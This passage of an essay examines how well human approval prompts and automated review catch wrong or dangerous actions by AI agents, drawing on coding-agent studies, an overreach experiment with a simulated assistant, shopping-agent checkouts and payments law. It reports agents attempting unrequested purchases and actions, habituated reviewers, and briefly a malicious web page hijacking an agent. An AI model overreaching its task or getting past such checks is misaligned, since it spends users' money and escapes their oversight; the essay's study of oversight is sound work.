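When few requests are wrong (*w* is small), the catch rate *c* barely affects the result, so researchers have to plant errors. They also need to know *f*, the share of correct requests that the reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. If a reviewer rubber-stamps requests, *c* equals *f*, so the gap between the two shows how much the reviewer's answers depend on what the requests contain.

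Published approval rates are hard to interpret for this reason. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to take a single step, such as running a command. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad. The rise from 93% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent improved. Neither figure covers people who have turned the prompts off.

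Users of Claude Code don't approve everything it asks them to. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. The comparison is imperfect because a plan gives the reader more to disagree with, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for changes.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also planted errors in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

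Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, the margin of error is about two points either way.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts. If they refused them about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, around 3% of the time, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one, which would be very close to rubber-stamping.

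Differences between testers may also explain part of the decline. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the people who met the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the planted command's position.

Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default in Claude Code, and a low human catch rate helped its case. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, but knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that automated review is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. The experiment shows how a large group of testers behaved, and a careful person may be able to do much better.

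### An old problem with warnings

Security researchers have studied this kind of decline for years. They call it habituation, meaning that people respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise some of the main studies in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog without much thought when it resembles familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt reported that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

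Asking people to confirm more often can make them less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), by Emre Turan, compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer sees more of the dangerous actions in the busier system, but by the three-hundredth approval she is tired and used to clicking yes. Turan argues that the safest policy is to ask about some actions and let the rest through.

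Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests on a short list and 5% on a long list that includes every request. Let *s* be the share of all dangerous requests that reach the short list. The short list catches more of them overall if:

*s* × 17% > 5%

Filtering does better than asking about everything when *s*, the share of dangerous requests the filter finds, is more than about 29%. If the filter found a third of them, the reviewer would catch about 6% of the dangers instead of 5%. That is still terrible, so reducing the number of prompts helps only if people also catch far more of the dangerous requests they still see.

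### An assistant that does more than it was asked

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested everyday decisions, including two small purchases. Yan preregistered the experiment, publicly fixing the main analyses before collecting data. In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults from outside the software industry, and 113 remained after the planned exclusions.

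Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested. The requests were in plain language.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

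- **Case by case:** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** An AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

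| | Case by case | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Approved $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |

The people who decided case by case were clearly checking, since they refused 59.6% of the actions that overreached but only 5.9% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, enough time to read a sentence.

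The 53.9% under automated review also measures human decisions, because the model passed every case of overreach to the participant. That group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were overreach. It blocked slightly less overreach than the group that saw all 18, although fewer prompts and a higher share of overreach might have been expected to help. The difference is small enough to be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

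### Rules that mostly said "ask"

In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance did worst, even though they could think before the assistant started interrupting them. They chose "ask", which leaves the decision to a later confirmation step, for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules about money. At that step, they approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests they saw. Another 15 requests went ahead automatically under "allow" rules.

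This result bears on the argument that a limit set calmly in advance is better than a hurried tap. Yan's participants could have decided early but mostly postponed the decision. However, the rules they could set were much cruder than the limits in an AP2 mandate. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so a "never" rule would have blocked the ride they needed. They couldn't write a rule such as "up to $40, for the airport ride only". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people would set specific limits.

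The own-rules group's approval rates for the insurance and the lounge pass may also be too high, because only people who had chosen "ask" for money saw those requests, and people who had chosen "never" might have been more cautious. That can't explain the whole difference between groups, because 31 of the 35 participants saw both requests. Even if the other four had refused, the approval rate for each purchase would have been 54% (19 of 35), which is still higher than in the other groups. However, the groups are small, and the margin over automated review is narrow for the insurance.

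Yan can't explain why people with their own rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone, so assignment was only partly random. Among the 94 people from the first stage, the own-rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the case-by-case group, but it had only 16 members. In the full sample, the own-rules group's difference from case-by-case approval remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from automated review did not.

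The day was also scripted, and participants could not actually lose $12. With real money at stake, they might have refused the insurance more often or thought harder about whether they wanted it.

Some participants who approved overreach may have wanted the action. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed the suggestion. In the case-by-case group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. People seem to have judged the actions themselves, so the share of overreach they blocked understates how closely they read the requests.

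Yan had also asked everyone beforehand what an assistant should do in similar situations. In the own-rules group, people who had answered "never" to a matching example received 56 overreach requests and approved 24. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and others may have stopped paying attention, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Why one study found 14% and another 60%

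Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw more informative screens did better.

| | Requests per person | Wrong requests | What people read | Catch rate | Right requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
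| Anthropic | Varied, more than 50 in some sessions | One per session | Computer commands | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | Short description of the next action | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, case by case | 18 | 7 | Plain-language description | 59.6% | 5.9% |

Much of the difference between Anthropic's result and Yan's may come from how often people saw a bad request. Someone who sees overreach in seven of 18 requests soon learns to check what the assistant asks for. A tester in Anthropic's study might have seen fifty harmless prompts before the dangerous one, and learned that reading them was a waste of time.

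The participants also had different jobs. Yan told people, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", while Anthropic's testers were there to do a coding task, which the prompts interrupted. A buyer who opens her phone to approve an order is somewhere between the two, depending on what else she is doing.

Coding prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show commands instead of the commands' effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A low catch rate can therefore include people who looked carefully and couldn't see the problem. This explanation is weaker for Anthropic's study, because the planted command was clearly dangerous. It also doesn't explain why the catch rate fell during the session, unless the later commands were harder to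 read.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt often left out the evidence people needed. In one of their examples, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had said to send only summary totals, but the agent had earlier copied the raw invoices into the file. Even someone who reads every word of a conventional prompt can't see that the invoices are there. A buyer has the same problem if the approval screen shows "running shoes, $94" but not the size.

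The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. Researchers could test the effect of error frequency by giving everyone the same plain-language purchases, but making one in five wrong for some people and one in fifty for others. If the second group caught a much smaller share of the errors, then as shopping agents improved, buyers would receive fewer wrong carts but miss a larger share of them.

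### From commands to carts

A limited search of the research literature found no experiment that put incorrect carts into real agent checkouts and counted how often buyers rejected them. Predictions about what buyers will do therefore have to rely on evidence from these other settings.

A cart is easier to read than a command and is closer to a plan, which Claude Code users often reject. Few people approve 50 orders in an afternoon, so the 17% that Anthropic found early in a session is probably a better comparison than the later 5%. But Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that habits can carry over between screens that look alike. A buyer who approves two orders a month might still treat the confirmation screen like the many other pop-ups on her phone.

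In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to watch recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, and decide whether to let it continue. Each mock website, some of which were shops, contained a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors. One participant didn't want an agent to shop at all "because it's my money". Participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

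However, they tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One person accepted the trash bags it chose, then returned to the website, noticed that the bags might be a smaller size and said they wouldn't have picked those. Another said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Although these people were paying attention, they were accepting or rejecting one product, not choosing among several.

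It is harder to tell how many manipulations the participants themselves caught. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants supervising it avoided those five between 25% and 82% of the time. These percentages are rough because only about half the participants supervised each task.

Longer tasks create more opportunities for mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people working with a computer-use agent got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at the first task, 5 of 10 at the second and 10 of 12 at the third. They missed small errors that had large effects. Eight participants also wanted to do something else while the agent worked. Shopping agents are meant to let buyers do this, so buyers will often approve a cart after thinking about something else.

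Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked eight people to find agents' mistakes in tasks that included filling a shopping cart and booking a trip. The participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, two of which were hotel bookings. In one of those bookings, the agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it wasn't obvious whether that was a mistake. In many purchases, whether a choice is a mistake depends on the buyer. Almost anyone would consider a wrong shoe size an error, but some buyers would accept paying $15 more for a better location.

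Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, with 48 people, measured time and preferences but not how often participants caught errors. Many participants thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and needed few checks, although agents often got it wrong. Buyers may therefore check the everyday orders they delegate most often least carefully.

### What a fingerprint adds

A fingerprint or face scan might make the buyer stop and read. The closest evidence comes from online banking. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 bank customers to pay two invoices by transfer. During the second transfer, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and showed the fraudulent details on the confirmation page. To complete the transfer, customers had to enter a one-time password from a separate device, the same method they used with their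 own bank.

Most participants didn't verify the transfers. Many others checked them against the details on the confirmation page, which the researchers had altered, instead of the original invoice. People with a technical background were less likely to be fooled. Getting a password from another device takes more effort than touching a sensor, so a fingerprint alone seems unlikely to make buyers read more carefully.

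Buyers using a shopping agent could easily repeat the mistake of the customers who checked against the wrong page. If the agent misreads a request for red shoes as one for blue, its chat message and the approval screen will both show blue shoes, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The buyer has to compare the screen with what she originally wanted. Haupert and Gabert's customers had an invoice to check against, but a buyer who asked for shoes last week may have only her memory.

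### A correct cart after a sales pitch

Careful checking also can't catch everything that goes wrong before the cart appears. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a real e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. When a conventional search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to persuade them.

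Few people noticed that the system was promoting particular books. Salvi and colleagues asked participants which books it had promoted and scored them on the percentage of their answers that were correct, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9%. It fell to 9.5% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions, although the chatbot also persuaded fewer people in that case.

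These scores measure whether people noticed the steering, not how often a confirmation step would catch it. A buyer in the same position could read the title and price, find both correct, and approve a book that the chatbot had talked her into. It isn't clear that she would regret it. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. In the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points after participants learned which books were sponsored.

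### How to measure it at a real checkout

An experiment on real purchases would need up to about 385 wrong carts to estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points. If each buyer approved two carts a week and researchers made one in 50 wrong, each buyer would see about two planted errors a year, so the experiment would need around 185 buyers for a full year. A large company could collect the data much faster, but it would have to cancel any wrong order that a customer approved and explain why it had planted the error.

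Companies could also get a rough estimate from ordinary sales records, without planting anything. Let *R* be the number of carts that buyers refuse because something is wrong, and *W* the number of approved orders that they later return because the agent bought the wrong thing. Then:

estimated catch rate = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

If buyers refuse 300 wrong carts and return 200 wrong orders, the estimate is that they catch 60% of wrong carts at confirmation. The true figure would probably be lower, because some buyers won't notice they received the wrong thing, and others won't bother to send it back.

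## Whether the confirmation step gets switched off

Careless confirmation is a problem only while agents still ask for it. There is a simple argument that they will soon stop asking:

1. As people delegate more purchases, their agents send more requests for approval.
2. Each request costs the buyer some time and the seller some sales.
3. Buyers, the companies behind the assistants, and merchants therefore all gain from fewer requests.
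4. So confirmation gives way to advance permission, such as an open mandate, or to automated checks.

Many people who use coding agents have already switched off the confirmation step. Most shoppers haven't, but agents that can make payments have been available to them for less than two years, and several of the main services still require confirmation for every purchase.

### More orders don't make each check less useful

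The first premise is true if every purchase needs its own approval, but shopping produces far fewer requests than coding. A grocery order with 40 items needs one approval, while a coding agent may ask about every command. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Even a household that handed all its shopping to an agent would probably approve only a few orders a week.

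More orders also give the buyer more chances to stop a wrong one. Let *w* be the share of orders that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong orders she catches, *L* the amount she saves by stopping one, and *k* the cost of a check. Checking is worth her while if:

*w* × *c* × *L* > *k*

The number of orders multiplies both sides of the formula, so it cancels out. Suppose the buyer catches half the wrong orders, each one she stops saves her $20 in postage and trouble, and a check takes ten seconds, which costs about 8 cents if she values her time at $30 an hour. Checking is then worth it if more than one order in 120 is wrong. In Visa's benchmark, agents failed the task and bought something anyway in about 23% of runs. Even if many of those purchases were right by luck, a buyer who can catch mistakes has good reason to keep checking.

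Delegation can still undermine the check indirectly. If frequent requests wear down her attention until she catches only 5% of wrong orders, the break-even point rises to one wrong order in 12. It rises by the same amount if she stays attentive but a wrong order costs her only $2, perhaps because the shop refunds it without wanting it back. As agents improve, *w* also falls. Buyers will therefore probably drop the check first for cheap, repeated purchases by an agent with a good record, and keep it for expensive ones such as flights and laptops.

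The formula counts only the seconds a check takes, but the buyer also has to be available. Anthropic gave this as a reason for automated review when it first released the feature, explaining in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a developer who is asked about every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. A shopper waiting for limited-run tickets has the same problem.

### Sellers and buyers gain from different things

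There is good evidence that removing a step from checkout increases sales. In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2023) found that customers of an online retailer spent 28.5% more on average after they started using one-click checkout.

This supports the claim that sellers gain, but whether buyers gain is less clear. Some of the extra orders were probably for things people wanted but had found too tedious to buy. Others may have been impulse purchases that a second screen would have stopped. The seller earns money on both kinds, so a lost sale is not necessarily a loss for everyone, contrary to the third premise.

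Retailers care about extra steps. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Macy's asking how to make sure AI tools don't "add more friction". Walmart reported that people who used its Sparky assistant spent 35% more per order than the average customer. But that figure doesn't show what happens when a shop removes a confirmation, and people planning a large order may be more likely to ask an assistant for help.

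Assistant companies can also have a direct interest in switching off the confirmation step. According to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), Meta hopes that transaction fees will offset the cost of running its free assistant, Muse. If Meta earns a fee on each completed purchase, it loses one whenever a buyer changes her mind at the approval screen.

But merchants have to handle returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing, and some don't want outside agents at all. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split on how far to let agents into their sites. Amazon blocks outside agents but lets its own software finish a purchase, as with Auto Buy.

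An assistant company also has a reason to keep asking customers to confirm purchases while they are wary. A few unwanted orders in the first month could drive away a customer who had only just agreed to add a payment card.

### What coding agents' users did with their prompts

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from Claude Code, where users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A single click was enough to count, so most of the 62% may still have seen many prompts. By a stricter measure, 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

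By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule in advance that let some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, though it looks narrower, because a Python program can do almost anything that a shell command can. An open mandate that leaves out the product likewise permits more than it appears to.

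Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a separate AI check reviews each action and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode stayed optional for large organisations at first, and people who had already chosen a default kept it. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Most people never open the settings, so a change of default can remove a confirmation step from far more sessions than users would by changing the setting themselves.

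Anthropic argues that the automated check works better than people do. In the study where testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part of that difference, but the experiment alone is strong evidence that many developers lost little protection when the prompts disappeared.

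The result may not carry over to shopping. A command that deletes a production database is dangerous for almost everyone, so a model can learn to recognise it, but whether a pair of shoes is wrong depends on what the buyer wanted. Automated review could compare the cart with her request and catch a size 9 where she had asked for 10.5, which no signature check under AP2 would do. It would not catch a colour she hates, such as lime green, unless she had told her agent about it.

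### Purchases in Claude's browser extension

Anthropic treated purchases as a special case when it reduced approvals for other actions. The Claude in Chrome extension lets Anthropic's assistant, Claude, read web pages, click and fill in forms. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Claude would approve safe browser actions automatically. A check compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. Users can switch automatic approval off and approve actions themselves.

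According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August 2026, users could choose between approving each action, automatic review, and no approvals, but Claude could not make purchases or financial transactions in any of the three modes. It also could not handle sensitive card data. Anthropic advised users to supervise Claude closely during work that involves money and to consider going back to manual approval.

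Anthropic's October announcement about the other apps doesn't mention purchases. The August rules were stricter than a confirmation step, because users couldn't approve a purchase even if they wanted to. They show that a company can drop approval for thousands of small actions and still block purchases. The ban may not last. A ban on purchases is easy to maintain in a product that people mainly use for other work.

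### Interrupting works badly when payment takes seconds

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study that compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

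Kostov, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, repeats Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene "only when needed". That is a sensible way to supervise a capable assistant. The Decoder was less impressed and wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but the agent still completed about nine steps in ten without interruption. A user might also interrupt the agent just to add a detail, rather than to correct it.

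Experience also may not explain the change in people's behaviour, because those who dislike handing over control may give up on the product long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code asked for every approval by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit a preference they had from the start.

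Whatever the explanation, a user needs time to interrupt an agent. In Anthropic's study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. A developer who glances at the screen halfway through can stop the agent and save much of the work. A shopping agent might spend ten minutes comparing shoes, but once it has picked a pair, it can pay in seconds. The buyer could interrupt the search if she were watching, but she delegated it to avoid having to watch.

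After payment, the closest a buyer can come to interrupting a purchase is cancelling it. But with a cancellation window like Auto Buy's, the purchase goes ahead if the buyer does nothing, whereas a confirmation step would have stopped it. That may be fine for printer ink, but a right to cancel a non-refundable flight is useless unless the airline or the agent's company agrees to honour it.

An agent could also decide for itself when to stop and ask. On the most complex coding tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Shopping agents seem worse at recognizing when to ask. Wahba describes agents in Visa's test that didn't know which questions to ask, such as whether a television had to work with games, and an agent that doesn't notice what information it lacks won't pause at the right moment.

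### Black Friday 2026

If shoppers were following the same path as developers, the busiest shopping weekend of 2026 should have shown some sign of it. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used it to choose products (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*), but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (0.016%).

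Other figures also suggest that agents make a tiny share of purchases. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture Song, estimated that agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents over that weekend, or about $1 for every $2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments it had processed over the same days a year earlier.

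These numbers are a serious problem for the first premise, at least for now. Millions of people let AI suggest a product, but hardly any let it place the order. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it with payments. So people have delegated the tedious work of searching but still make the purchase themselves, which takes a few taps. Some may never want to delegate more. Landymore quotes a marketing director who said that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved", since many people enjoy it.

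It is too early to tell whether the confirmation step will be switched off. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back. Oteh, of Accenture Song, thinks agents could make 10% of these purchases next year. Her firm advises companies on this sort of change, so it benefits if retailers believe her, and a rise from under 1% to 10% in one year would be extraordinary. Still, visits to US retail sites that start from an AI assistant rose 393% in a year, according to research that Wahba cites, although they remained below 1% of retailers' traffic.

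### Services that still ask every time

The figures show so few purchases without a confirmation partly because usage is low and partly because many of the new agents pay through Stripe's Link wallet, which requires approval for each purchase.

Stripe opened Link to agents in April 2026. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced that buyers could review and approve each spend request in an app or on the web. According to *Enable agents to spend*, Stripe's guide for developers, each request covers a specific amount at a specific seller. Once the buyer approves it, Link issues a single-use payment credential. The buyer has to approve with a fingerprint, a face scan or something similar, not a password, so that "only a human in the loop can approve spend requests".

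In April, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* had offered buyers a looser alternative to approving the amount of each purchase. They could approve a budget and let the agent handle the rest. The June FAQ and the September developer guide describe only individual approvals. Stripe may have withdrawn the budget option, postponed it, or kept it for particular partners. Still, the idea was there from the beginning, and a budget would put the fourth premise into practice.

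The approval rule hasn't deterred the companies that build agents. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that Link supported about 70 agents in September and about 200 by mid-October, including Muse and Grok Bot. According to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026), buyers who use Muse approve each payment in the chat. ChatGPT Wallet, which doesn't use Link for agents' purchases, has a similar rule.

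Claude Code's users could turn the prompts off, and many did. Most people who shop through Muse or a ChatGPT agent can't, so nobody knows how many would. This makes the comparison with coding agents less informative than it looks. The approval rule may also explain part of the low volume, if some buyers decided that an agent that needs their fingerprint saves them too little effort. Stripe could find out by offering a random half of Link's buyers a small monthly budget that agents could spend without approval for each purchase, and comparing how much the two groups bought, returned and disputed.

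### One-click ordering and contactless cards

Shoppers have given up confirmation steps before. Amazon applied for a patent on one-click ordering in September 1997 and received it two years later. A customer whose card and address were on file could place an order with a single click, without a cart or a review page. Amazon sued Barnes & Noble in 1999 over a similar feature and won a preliminary order that led Barnes & Noble to add a second click. An appeals court lifted the order in 2001. The lawsuit is some evidence that Amazon thought removing the extra click was valuable. The patent expired in 2017, and since then any shop in the US has been free to offer one-click ordering.

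Contactless cards show a slower change. A contactless payment in a British shop normally needs no PIN if it is below a limit. That limit was £10 in 2007 and rose to £20 in 2012, £30 in 2015, £45 in April 2020 and £100 in October 2021. Since March 2026, card providers have been able to set their own limits. Banks and regulators kept the PIN but raised the amount that people could spend without one. Each increase came either after several years of experience with the previous limit or during a pandemic, when people didn't want to touch keypads.

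Contactless payments still require an occasional check. The EU regulation that requires two proofs of identity for online payments also covers contactless ones. It exempts a tap of up to €50, but only while the taps since the last full check total no more than €150 or number no more than five. A shopping agent's budget could work in much the same way, with small orders going through without confirmation until their total reaches a limit and the buyer has to confirm.

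Both precedents support the prediction that the confirmation step will be switched off for convenience on small, familiar purchases. But in both cases the buyer still chose what to buy. A customer who taps a card for a sandwich or buys a book with one click has already seen the item, and a PIN mainly protects her from a thief. When an agent has chosen the product, the confirmation step may be the only time she sees it before it is bought, so removing that step takes away much more than removing a PIN does.

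Companies sometimes restore a confirmation step after removing it. Apple once allowed in-app purchases for 15 minutes after someone entered a password, without asking for it again. Some parents entered the password once and then found charges from a child's game. In 2014 Apple agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain express consent before charging for in-app purchases. Many unwanted orders from shopping agents could well lead to a similar reversal.

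### When people stop choosing what to buy

If automated checks became good enough to catch nearly every wrong order, a buyer might lose nothing by giving up confirmation, but buyers as a group could still end up worse off. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy serves people partly because it depends on them as workers and customers. Companies make what people will pay for. They worry that AI could replace people in more and more of these roles, without any sudden takeover, until production no longer has to respond to what people want.

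Much of that argument is about work. If AI does most jobs, people may earn a smaller share of income and have less to spend. Delegated shopping could weaken the same connection even while people have plenty of money, because a shoe company would sell more by appealing to the agents that choose the shoes. In an early sign of this, small changes to a product's description won it more sales from AI buyers in the 2025 mock online shop, although the product was no better. A company that can gain customers this way has less reason to improve its products.

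One objection is that people's choices are a flawed guide to what they want. People respond to advertising, skip the fine print and forget to cancel subscriptions. An agent that worked only for its buyer could compare durability and return terms across a hundred shops, and producers would then have to compete on things most people never check. The buyer still owns the money and sets the goal, so on this view a good agent makes production more responsive to what she wants.

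That seems right for an agent that predicts her preferences accurately and serves only her interests, so the disagreement depends mainly on the agent's quality and its owner's incentives. Keeping the confirmation step wouldn't settle it. A buyer who approves the only pair of shoes she sees sends producers much the same signal as one who never looked. Her refusals and returns carry more information, but they reveal little about which of a company's rivals' shoes she would have preferred.

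Shoe companies have little reason to design for agents while agents place only one order in 6,150. If that share rose to 10%, which Oteh considers possible next year, some companies might.

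## Who bears the loss when an approved purchase is wrong

Some wrong orders will get through whether buyers confirm them carelessly or stop confirming them at all, and somebody has to pay for them. Under payments law, who pays depends first on whether the buyer authorised the payment. Her bank usually has to refund an unauthorised payment, such as one a thief made with her card. If she bought a coat and now regrets it, she authorised the payment and can complain only to the shop.

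A bad purchase by an agent is neither clearly authorized nor clearly unauthorized, because the buyer let the agent spend her money but didn't want it spent on this. US payments law mostly leaves the loss with her. EU law protects her better, although much of that protection comes from her right to return goods rather than from the rules on payments.

### How a recorded yes moves the loss

Suppose a buyer tells her bank that she never ordered a $94 pair of shoes. Under US law, the bank can make her pay only if it proves that she authorised the payment. Without evidence, the bank refunds her and usually takes the money back from the shop through a chargeback, so the shop loses the $94 and the shoes. If the shop can produce a signed mandate for those shoes, the chargeback will probably fail and she will have to pay.

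EU law gives such records less weight. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the bank must show that it authenticated a disputed payment. But a record that someone used the buyer's card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it.

### Debit cards in the US

Regulation E covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from a bank account. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when that person, such as a relative or colleague, spends more than she allowed. She is "fully liable" for the person's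 transfers until she tells the bank that they may no longer make them.

The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which includes the company that runs an AI model but not the model itself. If the buyer gave that company access to her account, the commentary seems to make her liable when the agent overspends. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, she made the payment herself, so it was authorised. She could argue that she never handed over her card, because the network issued a payment token, and that she gave access only within the token's limits. That argument is reasonable but might not succeed, because the commentary holds consumers liable in exactly the case where someone exceeds a limit.

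Lawyers disagree about who will bear the loss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, calls the position between user and bank "largely settled", with the user responsible. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns that AI purchases could "dramatically increase bank liability". Regulation E supports Goodwin's view if the agent merely made a mistake. Lande's warning is more plausible if the agent was hijacked, because the regulation's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud. The buyer might therefore pay for an unwanted television if her agent misread the request, while the bank would pay if a malicious web page had taken over the agent. The agent's logs may be the only way to tell which happened.

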